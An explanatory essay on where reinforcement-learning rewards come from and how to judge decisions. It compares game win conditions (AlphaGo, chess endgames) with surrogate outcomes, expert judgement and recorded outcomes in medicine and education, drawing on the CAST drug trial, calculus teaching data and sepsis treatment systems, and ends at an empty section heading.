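# Reinforcement learning from expert judgements in medicine and education, and how to tell whether a decision was good

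## Reinforcement learning and what a win condition supplies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and scoring. The system acts and receives a score for how well it did, and a training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has produced programs that play board games better than any person, and AI companies now use it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is harder to apply to medicine and teaching. A board game ends with a winner, but the results of a course of treatment or a school year may take years to appear, and qualified people may interpret them differently. Developers therefore base the score on recorded outcomes or expert judgement, and someone has to check whether those outcomes and judgements identify good decisions.

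### A game with five matches

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. If a small neural network has to learn this game, an *action* is one move, taking either one match or two. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. Here the policy is the network itself, which turns the number of matches left into a probability for each move. An *episode* is one complete game, from five matches to none. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the network did, and training aims to increase it. It is +1 if the network took the last match, −1 if its opponent did, and 0 at every move before the end. The reward is based on a *win condition*, a rule that determines, without anyone's opinion, whether a finished episode succeeded.

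At first the network moves at random. After a win, the training procedure raises the probability of every move the network made in that game, and after a loss it lowers them all. This is crude because it can make good moves less likely. For example, the right opening is to take two, because that leaves three and the network can then take whatever the opponent leaves. But if the network opens correctly and blunders on its next turn, it will lose, and the procedure will lower the probability of both moves.

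Playing many games corrects this. If both sides play at random after the opening move, the first player wins three games in four by taking two and only three in eight by taking one. Over thousands of games, taking two therefore brings more reward. A win condition scores whole games, so a single move can be judged only by its average result over many of them.

### Where the reward comes from

In the match game, a rule determines the reward. Few tasks outside games have such a rule. For language models, the closest equivalent is an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the answer key or code passes its tests. A reward computed this way is called a *verifiable reward*. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, defines it as a function that returns 1 when the model's answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. This closely resembles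 a win condition, but a person has to write the answer key or the tests, and if the key is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer.

Where no check exists, the reward has to come from somebody's judgement. The simplest method is for a doctor to read and score each answer, but training needs too many scores for this to be practical for most purposes. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical questions, and their model wrote sixteen answers to each question it trained on, so a single pass through the set would require about 320,000 scores.

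Developers therefore automate the judging. One way is to train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models need many such pairs and tend to learn superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting, or the biases of the people who did the marking. The other way is to use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades another model's answers. In the simplest version, the judge reads the question and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the training procedure rescales to between 0 and 1. Developers can also give the judge a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

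Reward models and LLM judges differ from automatic checks, although all of them run without a person present. A broken program fails its test whatever anyone thinks of it. A reward model predicts a person's opinion, and an LLM judge produces its own assessment.

### What the rules of Go supply

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Its rules give a learning system four things that are easy to overlook because every game has them.

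In a game, the result defines success, so nobody could later discover that someone else really won. In a clinic, a recovery is only evidence that the treatment was right, since people also recover after bad treatment.

Reading the result of a Go game also takes no human effort, because a program can count the board, but the designers first had to choose a suitable scoring rule. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring are not well defined when a game stops before the players have resolved their boundaries. For training, the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a program can apply to any final board. In a classroom, someone has to write a test, give it to the pupils and mark it before there is a score.

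The result of a game also covers everything that matters in it, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by a large margin. An exam mark is less complete, because it doesn't measure whether the pupil will ever choose to read another book on the subject.

Finally, a program can produce new results as often as needed by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million such games in about three days. A person who spent one minute judging each game would need about forty working years. A patient, by contrast, goes through an illness once, under one course of treatment, and no hospital would let a policy begin by treating people at random.

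Silver and colleagues took one shortcut to save computing time. The program resigned games that looked clearly lost, so its own forecast replaced the result of a finished game. The researchers made it play a tenth of the games to the end regardless, counted how often it could still have won after the point where it would have resigned, and set the resignation threshold to keep such mistakes below 5%. They could check the forecast because playing a game to the end always gave the true result.

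### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The first version of AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, started by learning from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move the human player had made. It predicted correctly 57.0% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups.

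They then made a copy of this network and trained it on winning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of zero until the end of the game and then +1 or −1. The update has the same form as in the match game:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ stands for the network's adjustable weights, p(a|s) for the probability it gives to move a in position s, and z for the final result. A win shifts the weights to make the moves of that game more likely, and a loss makes them less likely. The retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one. In March 2016 a later version of the full program defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

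AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games altogether and started from random play. In each position it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, and the moves that the search visited most often became a better policy than the network's own first guess. Training then pulled the network towards the search. Silver and colleagues give the quantity that training minimised as

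l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the gap between the network's forecast v and the actual winner z. The second penalises the gap between the network's move probabilities p and the search's probabilities π, and the last keeps the weights θ from growing too large. None of the terms uses human moves. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol and won 100 games to 0.

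That score does not measure the effect of human data alone, because the newer program also had a better network design. The researchers found that two of the design changes each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins three games in four. In a fairer test from the same paper, they trained a network of identical design to predict human moves and compared it with the one that had learned from self-play. They checked both against the moves and results of professional games.

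| Network | Moves that matched the professional's | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network trained by self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting what a professional would do. It was also the weaker player: the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. (On predicting winners the paper contradicts itself, since its text gives the advantage to the human-trained network and its own figures, in the last column, give it the larger error.)

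Matching experts and winning are therefore different targets, and a system can get closer to one while falling behind on the other. Agreement with experts measures the first. Some of the imitating network's weakness may come from the players it learned from, whose skill is described inconsistently. The 2016 paper calls the players on the server experts, the 2017 paper labels the same source amateur games, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write of amateur and professional games together. Even so, agreement would be a poor measure of winning, because the test in the table used professional games and still ranked the weaker system higher.

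Predicting human moves and winning are related targets. Silver and colleagues found in 2016 that small gains in predicting human moves brought large gains in playing strength. They also found that the network trained to imitate people was better at suggesting moves for the full program's search to examine than the stronger network trained to win. They thought this was probably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on wins narrows the choice to a single move. Expert moves were a good starting point and a good source of candidates, but they fell short as the final standard.

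### Move 37

The best-known example of the gap is move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, when AlphaGo left a group of stones it had been building and played in a fairly open area on the right of the board. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written during the match, records that the commentator Mike Redmond, a master player, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly. The blogger first took it for a beginner's move. Lee left his chair and took more than fifteen minutes to reply. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a magazine report of the European champion Fan Hui's reaction: "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

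If AlphaGo's reward had been the commentators' approval at the time, training would probably have steered it away from the move. Whether the move was good is less clear than its fame suggests. Hassabis (2026), who co-founded DeepMind, calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denies that it won the game and cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed it steadily ahead in the closing phase, and the blogger asks who except AlphaGo could now check the human commentators.

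The win doesn't show whether the move was good either, because the result depended on all of the more than one hundred moves AlphaGo made in that game. Rarity alone doesn't show whether a move was good. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only victory, had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google's figures.

### Grading a grandmaster

Chess offers a firmer way to judge single moves. It is also a hard test for the idea of a win condition, because grandmasters are near the top of human skill and it might seem that nobody is qualified to judge their play.

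*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines errors using the minimax value of each position, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. A move is an error if it makes that value worse for the player who made it. In the match game, a player who faces three matches is in a lost position, and a player who faces one, two, four or five can win. Taking one match from five is an error because it turns a won position into a lost one. No move from three is an error, because the position is already lost.

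Neither people nor computers can work out the minimax value of most chess positions. For positions with only a few pieces left, programs have worked it out and stored it in endgame tables. The study takes the positions that these tables cover from a large database of recorded games, and uses the tables rather than experts to label each move as an error or not. Amateurs err often in these positions, and the best players in the world still err often enough to measure.

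Outside the endgame, researchers have to rely on chess engines, programs that estimate how good a position is. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) mentions work by Guid and Bratko and by Alliot that used engines to compare players from different periods. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, chess programs have also found many mistakes in classic commentaries. Unlike an endgame table, an engine's estimate can be wrong. The reason to trust it is that the strongest engines beat every human player, which we know because chess has a win condition. A program that graded surgeons would have no comparable record of wins to justify trusting it.

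Disagreement with a judge, such as a chess engine, is evidence of error only to the extent that the judge is known to be better. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* compares people, move by move, with an engine of roughly their own level, and finds that departures from the engine's choices do not necessarily mean worse play and can even accompany better results. Even grandmasters can be graded in chess because the rules of the game determine whether a move is good, independently of anyone's skill, and an endgame table or a record of wins provides some of that information.

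### Mathematics with known answers

Language models have recently improved very quickly at mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard problems with known solutions. Tier 4 is its hardest part. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. For earlier models, Epoch AI reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

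The two ends of that range come from different versions of the test. When Epoch AI announced the corrected version in June 2026, it said the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures. The corrections also show how often a key written by specialists can be wrong. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. For GPT-5.4 Pro, at least, this access brought no visible advantage. Epoch AI found that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither the errors nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

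The scores do not prove that checkable answers caused the rise. They could have, since Gunjal and colleagues describe training on verifiable rewards as especially effective in mathematics and programming. But OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text), reinforcement learning and alignment together, without dividing the gain among them. To isolate the effect of checked rewards, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them. Known answers also make progress easy to see, whatever caused it. If models had improved just as much at advising a patient or explaining fractions to a child, there would have been no answer key to measure the improvement against.

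## What counts as a good decision in medicine and teaching

Anyone writing an answer key for medical advice would first have to decide what makes advice good. Players of a game like Go don't face that question, because a win combines three things: the result was good, the moves were right at least on average given what the player could see, and the player got what they wanted, since people who play Go are normally trying to win. Outside games, one of these can occur without the others. A patient can recover after a careless prescription, die after a careful one, or survive in a condition they would have very much wanted to avoid.

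### Right decisions with bad results

Suppose that 90% of patients with some illness survive on treatment A and 80% survive on treatment B, and that the treatments are otherwise equal. A is the right choice, although one in ten patients who receive it will still die. A doctor who gave A to one of those patients made no mistake.

If one patient receives A and a similar patient receives B, both survive 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and both die 2% of the time. Only the patient on A survives in 18% of such pairs, and only the patient on B in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). Someone who judged the treatments by a single pair would therefore see no difference 74% of the time and prefer the worse treatment 8% of the time. With a hundred patients on each, the worse treatment has more survivors only about 2% of the time.

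Averaging over many cases removes most of the effect of luck, as it did in the match game. But this requires many comparable patients, and a medical record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

Whether a decision was right also depends on what the doctor knew. Suppose a patient has a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. Prescribing it was right if it was the best drug for the infection and nothing suggested an allergy, but it was a serious error if the allergy was on the chart. A reward computed from the reaction alone would treat both cases the same. A fair judgement also has to cover the doctor's questions and tests, because a doctor might have been unaware of the allergy only because they never asked.

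### Whose aims the score serves

The first example was easy to judge because nearly everyone wants to survive. But suppose one treatment gives a patient five more years of life on average, with exhausting side effects, and another gives four years with hardly any. To compare them with a single score, someone has to decide how much a year with the side effects is worth. Call that value w, where 1 is as good as a year in good health and 0 is worth nothing. The first treatment scores 5w and the second scores 4, so the first is better when w is above 0.8.

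A patient who can put up with the side effects might set w at 0.9, which gives 4.5 against 4. Another might set it at 0.6, which gives 3 against 4. These two people have the same disease and the same evidence in front of them, and they should get different treatments. Clinical trials can establish the five years and the four, but w depends on the patient. A system trained with one fixed value of w will recommend the wrong treatment to one of them, however well it learns. (Patients with the same disease can also need different treatment because their bodies differ, but more medical data can help with that.)

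The weights matter most when treatment is preventive. According to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*, a review of treatments for people with damaged hearts, these patients usually feel relatively well and may need persuading, because from their point of view preventive treatment can only make life worse in the short term. A patient who declines may have misunderstood the risk, or may have understood it and still prefer to be left alone, and the refusal looks the same in the record either way.

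Scoring a decision also requires weighing one patient against another. Suppose a hospital's one free intensive-care bed would raise a 70-year-old's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, or a 30-year-old's from 40% to 60%. The older patient should get the bed if the goal is to save the most lives, since the gain is 30 percentage points rather than 20. But suppose the older patient could expect ten more years after surviving, and the younger one fifty. The bed would then add an average of three years for the older patient and ten for the younger, so the younger patient should get it if the goal is to save the most years. Medical evidence can establish the percentages, but it can't settle whether to count lives or years, or to give the bed to whoever arrived first. Developers who reward a system for average survival have chosen a rule, perhaps without noticing.

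Teachers face a similar problem, with more aims to weigh. A mathematics lesson might raise marks on Friday's test, leave pupils knowing more next year, or make them more willing to carry on with the subject. Drilling the likely questions for an hour probably helps most on Friday. That may be what a pupil needs if they are one mark short of a place on a nursing course, but a poor use of time for a pupil who would pass anyway and is starting to find mathematics dull. Parents and schools also have aims, which do not always match the pupil's.

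Marks in one year can also be a weak guide to a teacher's lasting effect. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, cite two earlier studies of schoolteachers. In one, a fifth of a teacher's effect on test scores remained the following year. In the other, about half of the effect in mathematics remained after one year and none after two. They also cite research which found that university students' ratings of professors affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. Ratings may therefore help predict later study even where they are a poor measure of knowledge.

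### Surrogate outcomes

Many important results take years to appear, so doctors and teachers rely on a *surrogate outcome*, an early or easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. For example, a doctor checks blood pressure rather than waiting for strokes, and a teacher gives a test at the end of term.

It is tempting to accept a surrogate because it predicts the real outcome, but prediction isn't enough. In the simplest case, the effect of a treatment on the real outcome is

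total effect = a × b + c

where a is how far the treatment moves the surrogate, b is how much each unit of that movement changes the real outcome, and c is everything the treatment does by other routes. A reward based on the surrogate measures only a. It will mislead if b is close to zero, which happens when the surrogate is a sign of damage rather than a cause of it. It will also mislead if c is large and harmful.

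### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people often have extra heartbeats, in which a lower chamber of the heart contracts too early, though they may not notice them. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s, and doctors came to see these beats as possible warning signs of a fatal rhythm disturbance. *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes* reports that doctors acted on this view for two decades without empirical evidence that doing so helped.

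Doctors had two reasons to expect that drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats would save lives. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that earlier studies had linked frequent extra beats to a higher risk of death, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible mechanism, in which a heart attack damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats, which can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping.

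Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, were good at removing extra heartbeats. Their makers advertised them vigorously and played down the drugs' own ability to disturb the heart's rhythm. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other for various rhythm problems. But *Management of ventricular arrhythmias occurring in patients after myocardial infarction* (1988), a review, had concluded that for some groups of heart-attack survivors the benefits did not justify treating extra beats that caused no symptoms.

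The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to test the belief. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, records that 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, after an encouraging pilot study, with a target of 4,400. Participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) to see whether any of them controlled the extra beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that this happened in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo.

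This design gave the belief an unusually good opportunity to succeed, since everyone in the comparison had already responded to a drug. After an average of ten months, these were the results for encainide and flecainide:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

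Patients on the drugs were about two and a half times as likely to die as those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one additional death for every 21 people treated. The researchers continued testing moricizine but ended that part early too, because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

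It is less certain why the drugs killed people. Maloney notes that drugs of this kind can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scarring and poor blood supply left by the heart attack. Either way, the harm came through c in the formula above. Maloney reports that beta blockers, an older class of drugs, did improve survival after a heart attack, though apparently not by suppressing extra beats. A learning system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe encainide and flecainide, and its reward would not have counted the lives that beta blockers saved.

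Doctors could hardly have discovered this from their own practice. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with twenty such patients would expect one or two to die in ten months on the drugs, and perhaps one without them. Heart-attack survivors die for many reasons, and their heart recordings looked better on the drugs. Reviewers who shared the belief would presumably have approved the prescriptions, as reviewers have approved other practices that later trials reversed.

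The deaths alone don't make prescribing the drugs in 1988 a bad decision, because nobody had the trial's results yet. Doctors knew of a correlation and a mechanism that supported prescribing them, but also knew that the drugs could disturb the heart rhythm of patients who often felt fine. A careful doctor could have decided either way, but testing the question in a trial was better than either choice.

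The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat these patients solely to suppress extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from May 2026, accepts the warning for people with damaged hearts after a heart attack but argues that doctors extended it to other kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied. A surrogate that fails for one drug and one group of patients may hold for others, so each combination needs its own evidence.

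### First-course marks and later-course marks

The closest counterpart in education comes from the United States Air Force Academy. Carrell and West used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, focusing on introductory calculus. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so good students cannot seek out good teachers. Everyone sits the same exam, and each professor marks one question for all the students, so a lenient professor can't inflate their own class's marks. Students must also take later courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics, even if they did badly in calculus.

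This let the researchers estimate how much each calculus professor raised students' marks in calculus and how much the professor raised the same students' marks in the later courses. Both effects were real but small. A professor one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out values are) above average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation in each case.

The professors who raised calculus marks most tended to raise later marks least. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Students of professors with more than three years' experience got lower calculus marks but higher later marks. The professor who ranked last for later marks ranked seventh for calculus marks and sixth in the students' ratings. Those ratings correlated positively with calculus marks (0.36) and negatively with later marks (−0.31).

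The correlation of −0.68 probably overstates the conflict, because it compares rankings built from estimates as though each professor's effect were known exactly. The variances and covariance in the study's main statistical model imply a correlation nearer −0.15, and the covariance is not statistically different from zero. The data therefore don't establish that raising calculus marks harms later learning. But they give good reason to doubt that calculus marks identify the teachers who help most later on, and the findings on experience and ratings, most of which are statistically significant, support that doubt.

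Carrell and West could only guess at the cause. Professors see the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may stick more closely to it while others teach the subject more broadly. Students who got a disappointing calculus mark may also have worked harder afterwards. In that case the later marks would make a weak teacher look better, so they too would be an imperfect measure of teaching.

### Feeling that one has learned

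Companies that run chatbots can collect users' ratings far more cheaply than exam results, so it matters whether students can tell how much they have learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019) with 149 introductory physics students at Harvard, whom they split at random into two groups. In the first class, on forces in balance, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other worked on the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solution. The groups swapped methods for the second class, on fluids. Both groups had the same handouts, slides and solutions. A colleague who had not seen the course materials wrote the tests, which the instructors did not see.

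Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile. Yet they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed. The researchers think students took the smoothness of the lecture as a sign that they were learning, and their own struggle as a sign that they were not. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately, which is one reason to prefer expert judges to beginners.

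Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran much the same experiment with 146 second-year medical students. Active sessions again raised test scores, by 0.27 standard deviations, but this time they also raised the feeling of learning, by 0.56. These students had done team-based learning in their first year, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two, so the sessions may have felt like less of a struggle. A third study, *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions*, found that students in a "flipped" course, which moves the lecture out of class time, felt that they learned more than students in a lecture course did, although exam scores were equivalent.

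The feeling of learning was wrong in one of these three experiments, right in another and irrelevant in the third. A developer therefore can't correct for it by simply reversing its sign, which makes it a hazardous reward for a tutoring system. Trials of AI tutors need a test as well as a questionnaire for the same reason. But Deslauriers and colleagues gave their tests at the end of each class, so the scores don't measure what students remembered a month later.

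### Cases on which everyone agrees

Many decisions in medicine and teaching are easier to judge than the discussion so far may suggest. Doctors do not debate whether to try to stop severe bleeding, or whether ten times the intended dose is a mistake. No competent teacher would tell a class that a half plus a third is two fifths. A critic could fairly say that a system that got all such decisions right would already be valuable.

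The objection is correct mainly when one option is at least as good as the others on every count and better on some. Experts agree easily in these cases because the weights make no difference. If the gentler treatment in the earlier example gave six years instead of four, it would be the better choice at any value of w from 0 to 1, and nobody would need to ask the patient how much the side effects mattered. Expert judgement can then work almost like an automatic check, and developers can use it to train out gross errors.

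Better evidence can move a decision into this group. After the arrhythmia trial, doctors could reject encainide and flecainide for those patients without weighing anything up, because the drugs made them more likely to die and most had few symptoms to relieve. Cardiologists had disagreed about a question of fact. But people can also agree about the facts and be wrong, and an emergency doesn't always settle the aim, since some patients have refused resuscitation in advance.

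The cases with agreed answers are also the least useful for telling good systems apart. Once a system avoids gross errors, all its answers to them earn the same reward, so it has nothing more to learn from them. Further training has to use choices such as five years against four, where the reward depends on a weight that somebody has to supply, or cases where the relevant outcome has not yet occurred.

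## Learning from recorded patient and student outcomes

Hospitals already record which patients survived, and schools record which pupils passed. A developer could use these outcomes to reward a system, instead of expert labels. For very ill patients, using survival as the reward also avoids much of the disagreement about what the system should aim for. The system might even learn to make better decisions than the people it learns from, whereas a system trained to copy doctors would copy their mistakes.

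A system that learns from records has to work with decisions that doctors and teachers have already made, often for reasons they didn't write down. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, could try a move and learn from the result of the game.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall dangerously, and intensive care doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. How much of each to give, and when, is still unsettled. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital to build a system that chooses both doses.

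The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 measurements, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, and a computer sorted steps with similar measurements into 750 groups. Each group is a *state*, and the system treats all patients in the same state alike. An *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each dose has five levels, from none to the highest, which makes 25 possible actions.

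The researchers then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. If 200 patients in one state were given a certain treatment, and 50 of them were in a second state four hours later, the probability of that move is 25%. They ignored moves that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the system to treatments that doctors used fairly often. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

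These counts are enough to calculate the value of every action in every state, meaning the reward it leads to on average if the system chooses well from then on:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · [R(s′) + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

The sum covers every possible next state s′. P(s′|s,a) is the probability, estimated from counts, of reaching s′ after action a in state s, R(s′) is the reward on arrival, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ, set at 0.99, reduces a reward's value by 1% for each step of delay. The computer starts with a random policy, calculates its values, switches every state to its highest-valued action, and repeats this until nothing changes. It learns only from the table of counts, and no patient receives a dose from the system.

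Komorowski and colleagues tested the system's policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5 and that of the doctors' own decisions at 56.9. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and it would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality.

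### Treatments that nobody gave

In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) applied much the same approach to mechanical ventilators. Their system, VentAI, sets the volume of each breath, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out, and the share of oxygen in the air. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 possible actions. Survival again earned +100 and death −100, and the estimated return based on these rewards was 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for doctors.

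Peine and colleagues illustrate VentAI with two men, aged 46 and 82, who both died, so each has a recorded reward of −100. For the same two patients, they estimate rewards of +96 and +98 under VentAI's settings. These figures are predictions based on what happened to other patients, and no record could confirm them because nobody ventilated these men as VentAI would have. By contrast, when AlphaGo Zero predicted that a game was lost, the researchers could check by playing it to the end.

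A model that accurately predicts the results of the treatments doctors gave can still be wrong about treatments they didn't give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), reporting that they had used their table to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate came within a tenth of a percentage point of the real one, which is good evidence that the table reproduces the results of ordinary treatment. But a policy has to depart from ordinary treatment to improve on it, and the simulation is much weaker evidence about such a policy.

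### Sicker patients get more treatment

Suppose a drug raises survival from 90% to 95% in mild cases and from 40% to 60% in severe ones. A hospital sees 500 patients of each kind, and its doctors sensibly give the drug mostly to the severe cases.

| | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 95 of 100 | 360 of 400 |
| Severe cases | 240 of 400 | 40 of 100 |
| All patients | 335 of 500 (67%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

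The drug helps both severe and mild cases, yet patients who received it died more often. A system that couldn't tell severe cases from mild ones would learn to withhold it. This problem is called *confounding*. Some factor, here the severity of the illness, affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

If the record includes severity, the system can compare severe cases with other severe cases, and the error disappears. The AI Clinician uses 48 measurements partly for this reason. But doctors also act on things nobody records, such as how a patient looks or what the family has asked for. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that their sepsis system consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these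 patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers don't conclude that the doctors were wrong, because families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and the data didn't include those decisions.

Komorowski and colleagues anticipated this problem. They excluded patients who died soon after their vasopressors stopped, because the doctors had probably given up trying to save them. Developers can make such a correction only when the record contains some trace of the reason for a decision.

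Confounding may also explain why patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's did best. The doctor and the system both tend to choose an ordinary dose when an illness takes an ordinary course, so their doses often match. Patients who are doing badly are more likely to get an unusual dose and also more likely to die.

### Deaths that come long after the decision

A patient's 72-hour record covers eighteen decisions, one every four hours, but the only reward is a single number that may arrive almost three months later. Working out which decisions led to that reward is the *credit assignment* problem. Thousands of repetitions solved it in the match game, but even large sets of hospital records contain few examples of each choice. The AI Clinician's training set held 13,666 admissions with about 14 steps each, or some 197,000 decisions, an average of about ten for each combination of its 750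 states and 25 actions. If the choice made at one four-hour step raised a patient's chance of survival from 80% to 81%, a direct comparison would need about 25,000 patients on each option to detect the difference reliably.

The table of counts makes better use of the data than a direct comparison, because an action's estimated value depends partly on the states it leads to, and many other patients have passed through those states. This works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argue that it does not. Within one four-hour step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, from which the system could learn to give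 vasopressors to people with normal pressure. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse but defend it as a first compromise between the available data and how fast the illness changes.

Jeter and colleagues also wanted intermediate rewards, for instance for keeping blood pressure at a safe level, so that the system could learn from results that follow quickly. Komorowski and colleagues answered that such rewards can fail as any surrogate outcome can, because trials have found treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened long-term survival. Both sides have a point, and the choice between them matters. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained ventilator policies for COVID-19 patients with rewards that mixed short-term measures, such as oxygenation, with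 final results, such as death. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well. When the researchers rescored those with different weights on the short-term and final parts, 44% turned out to be suboptimal, which means their apparent success had depended on the original choice of weights.

### Patients and results missing from the records

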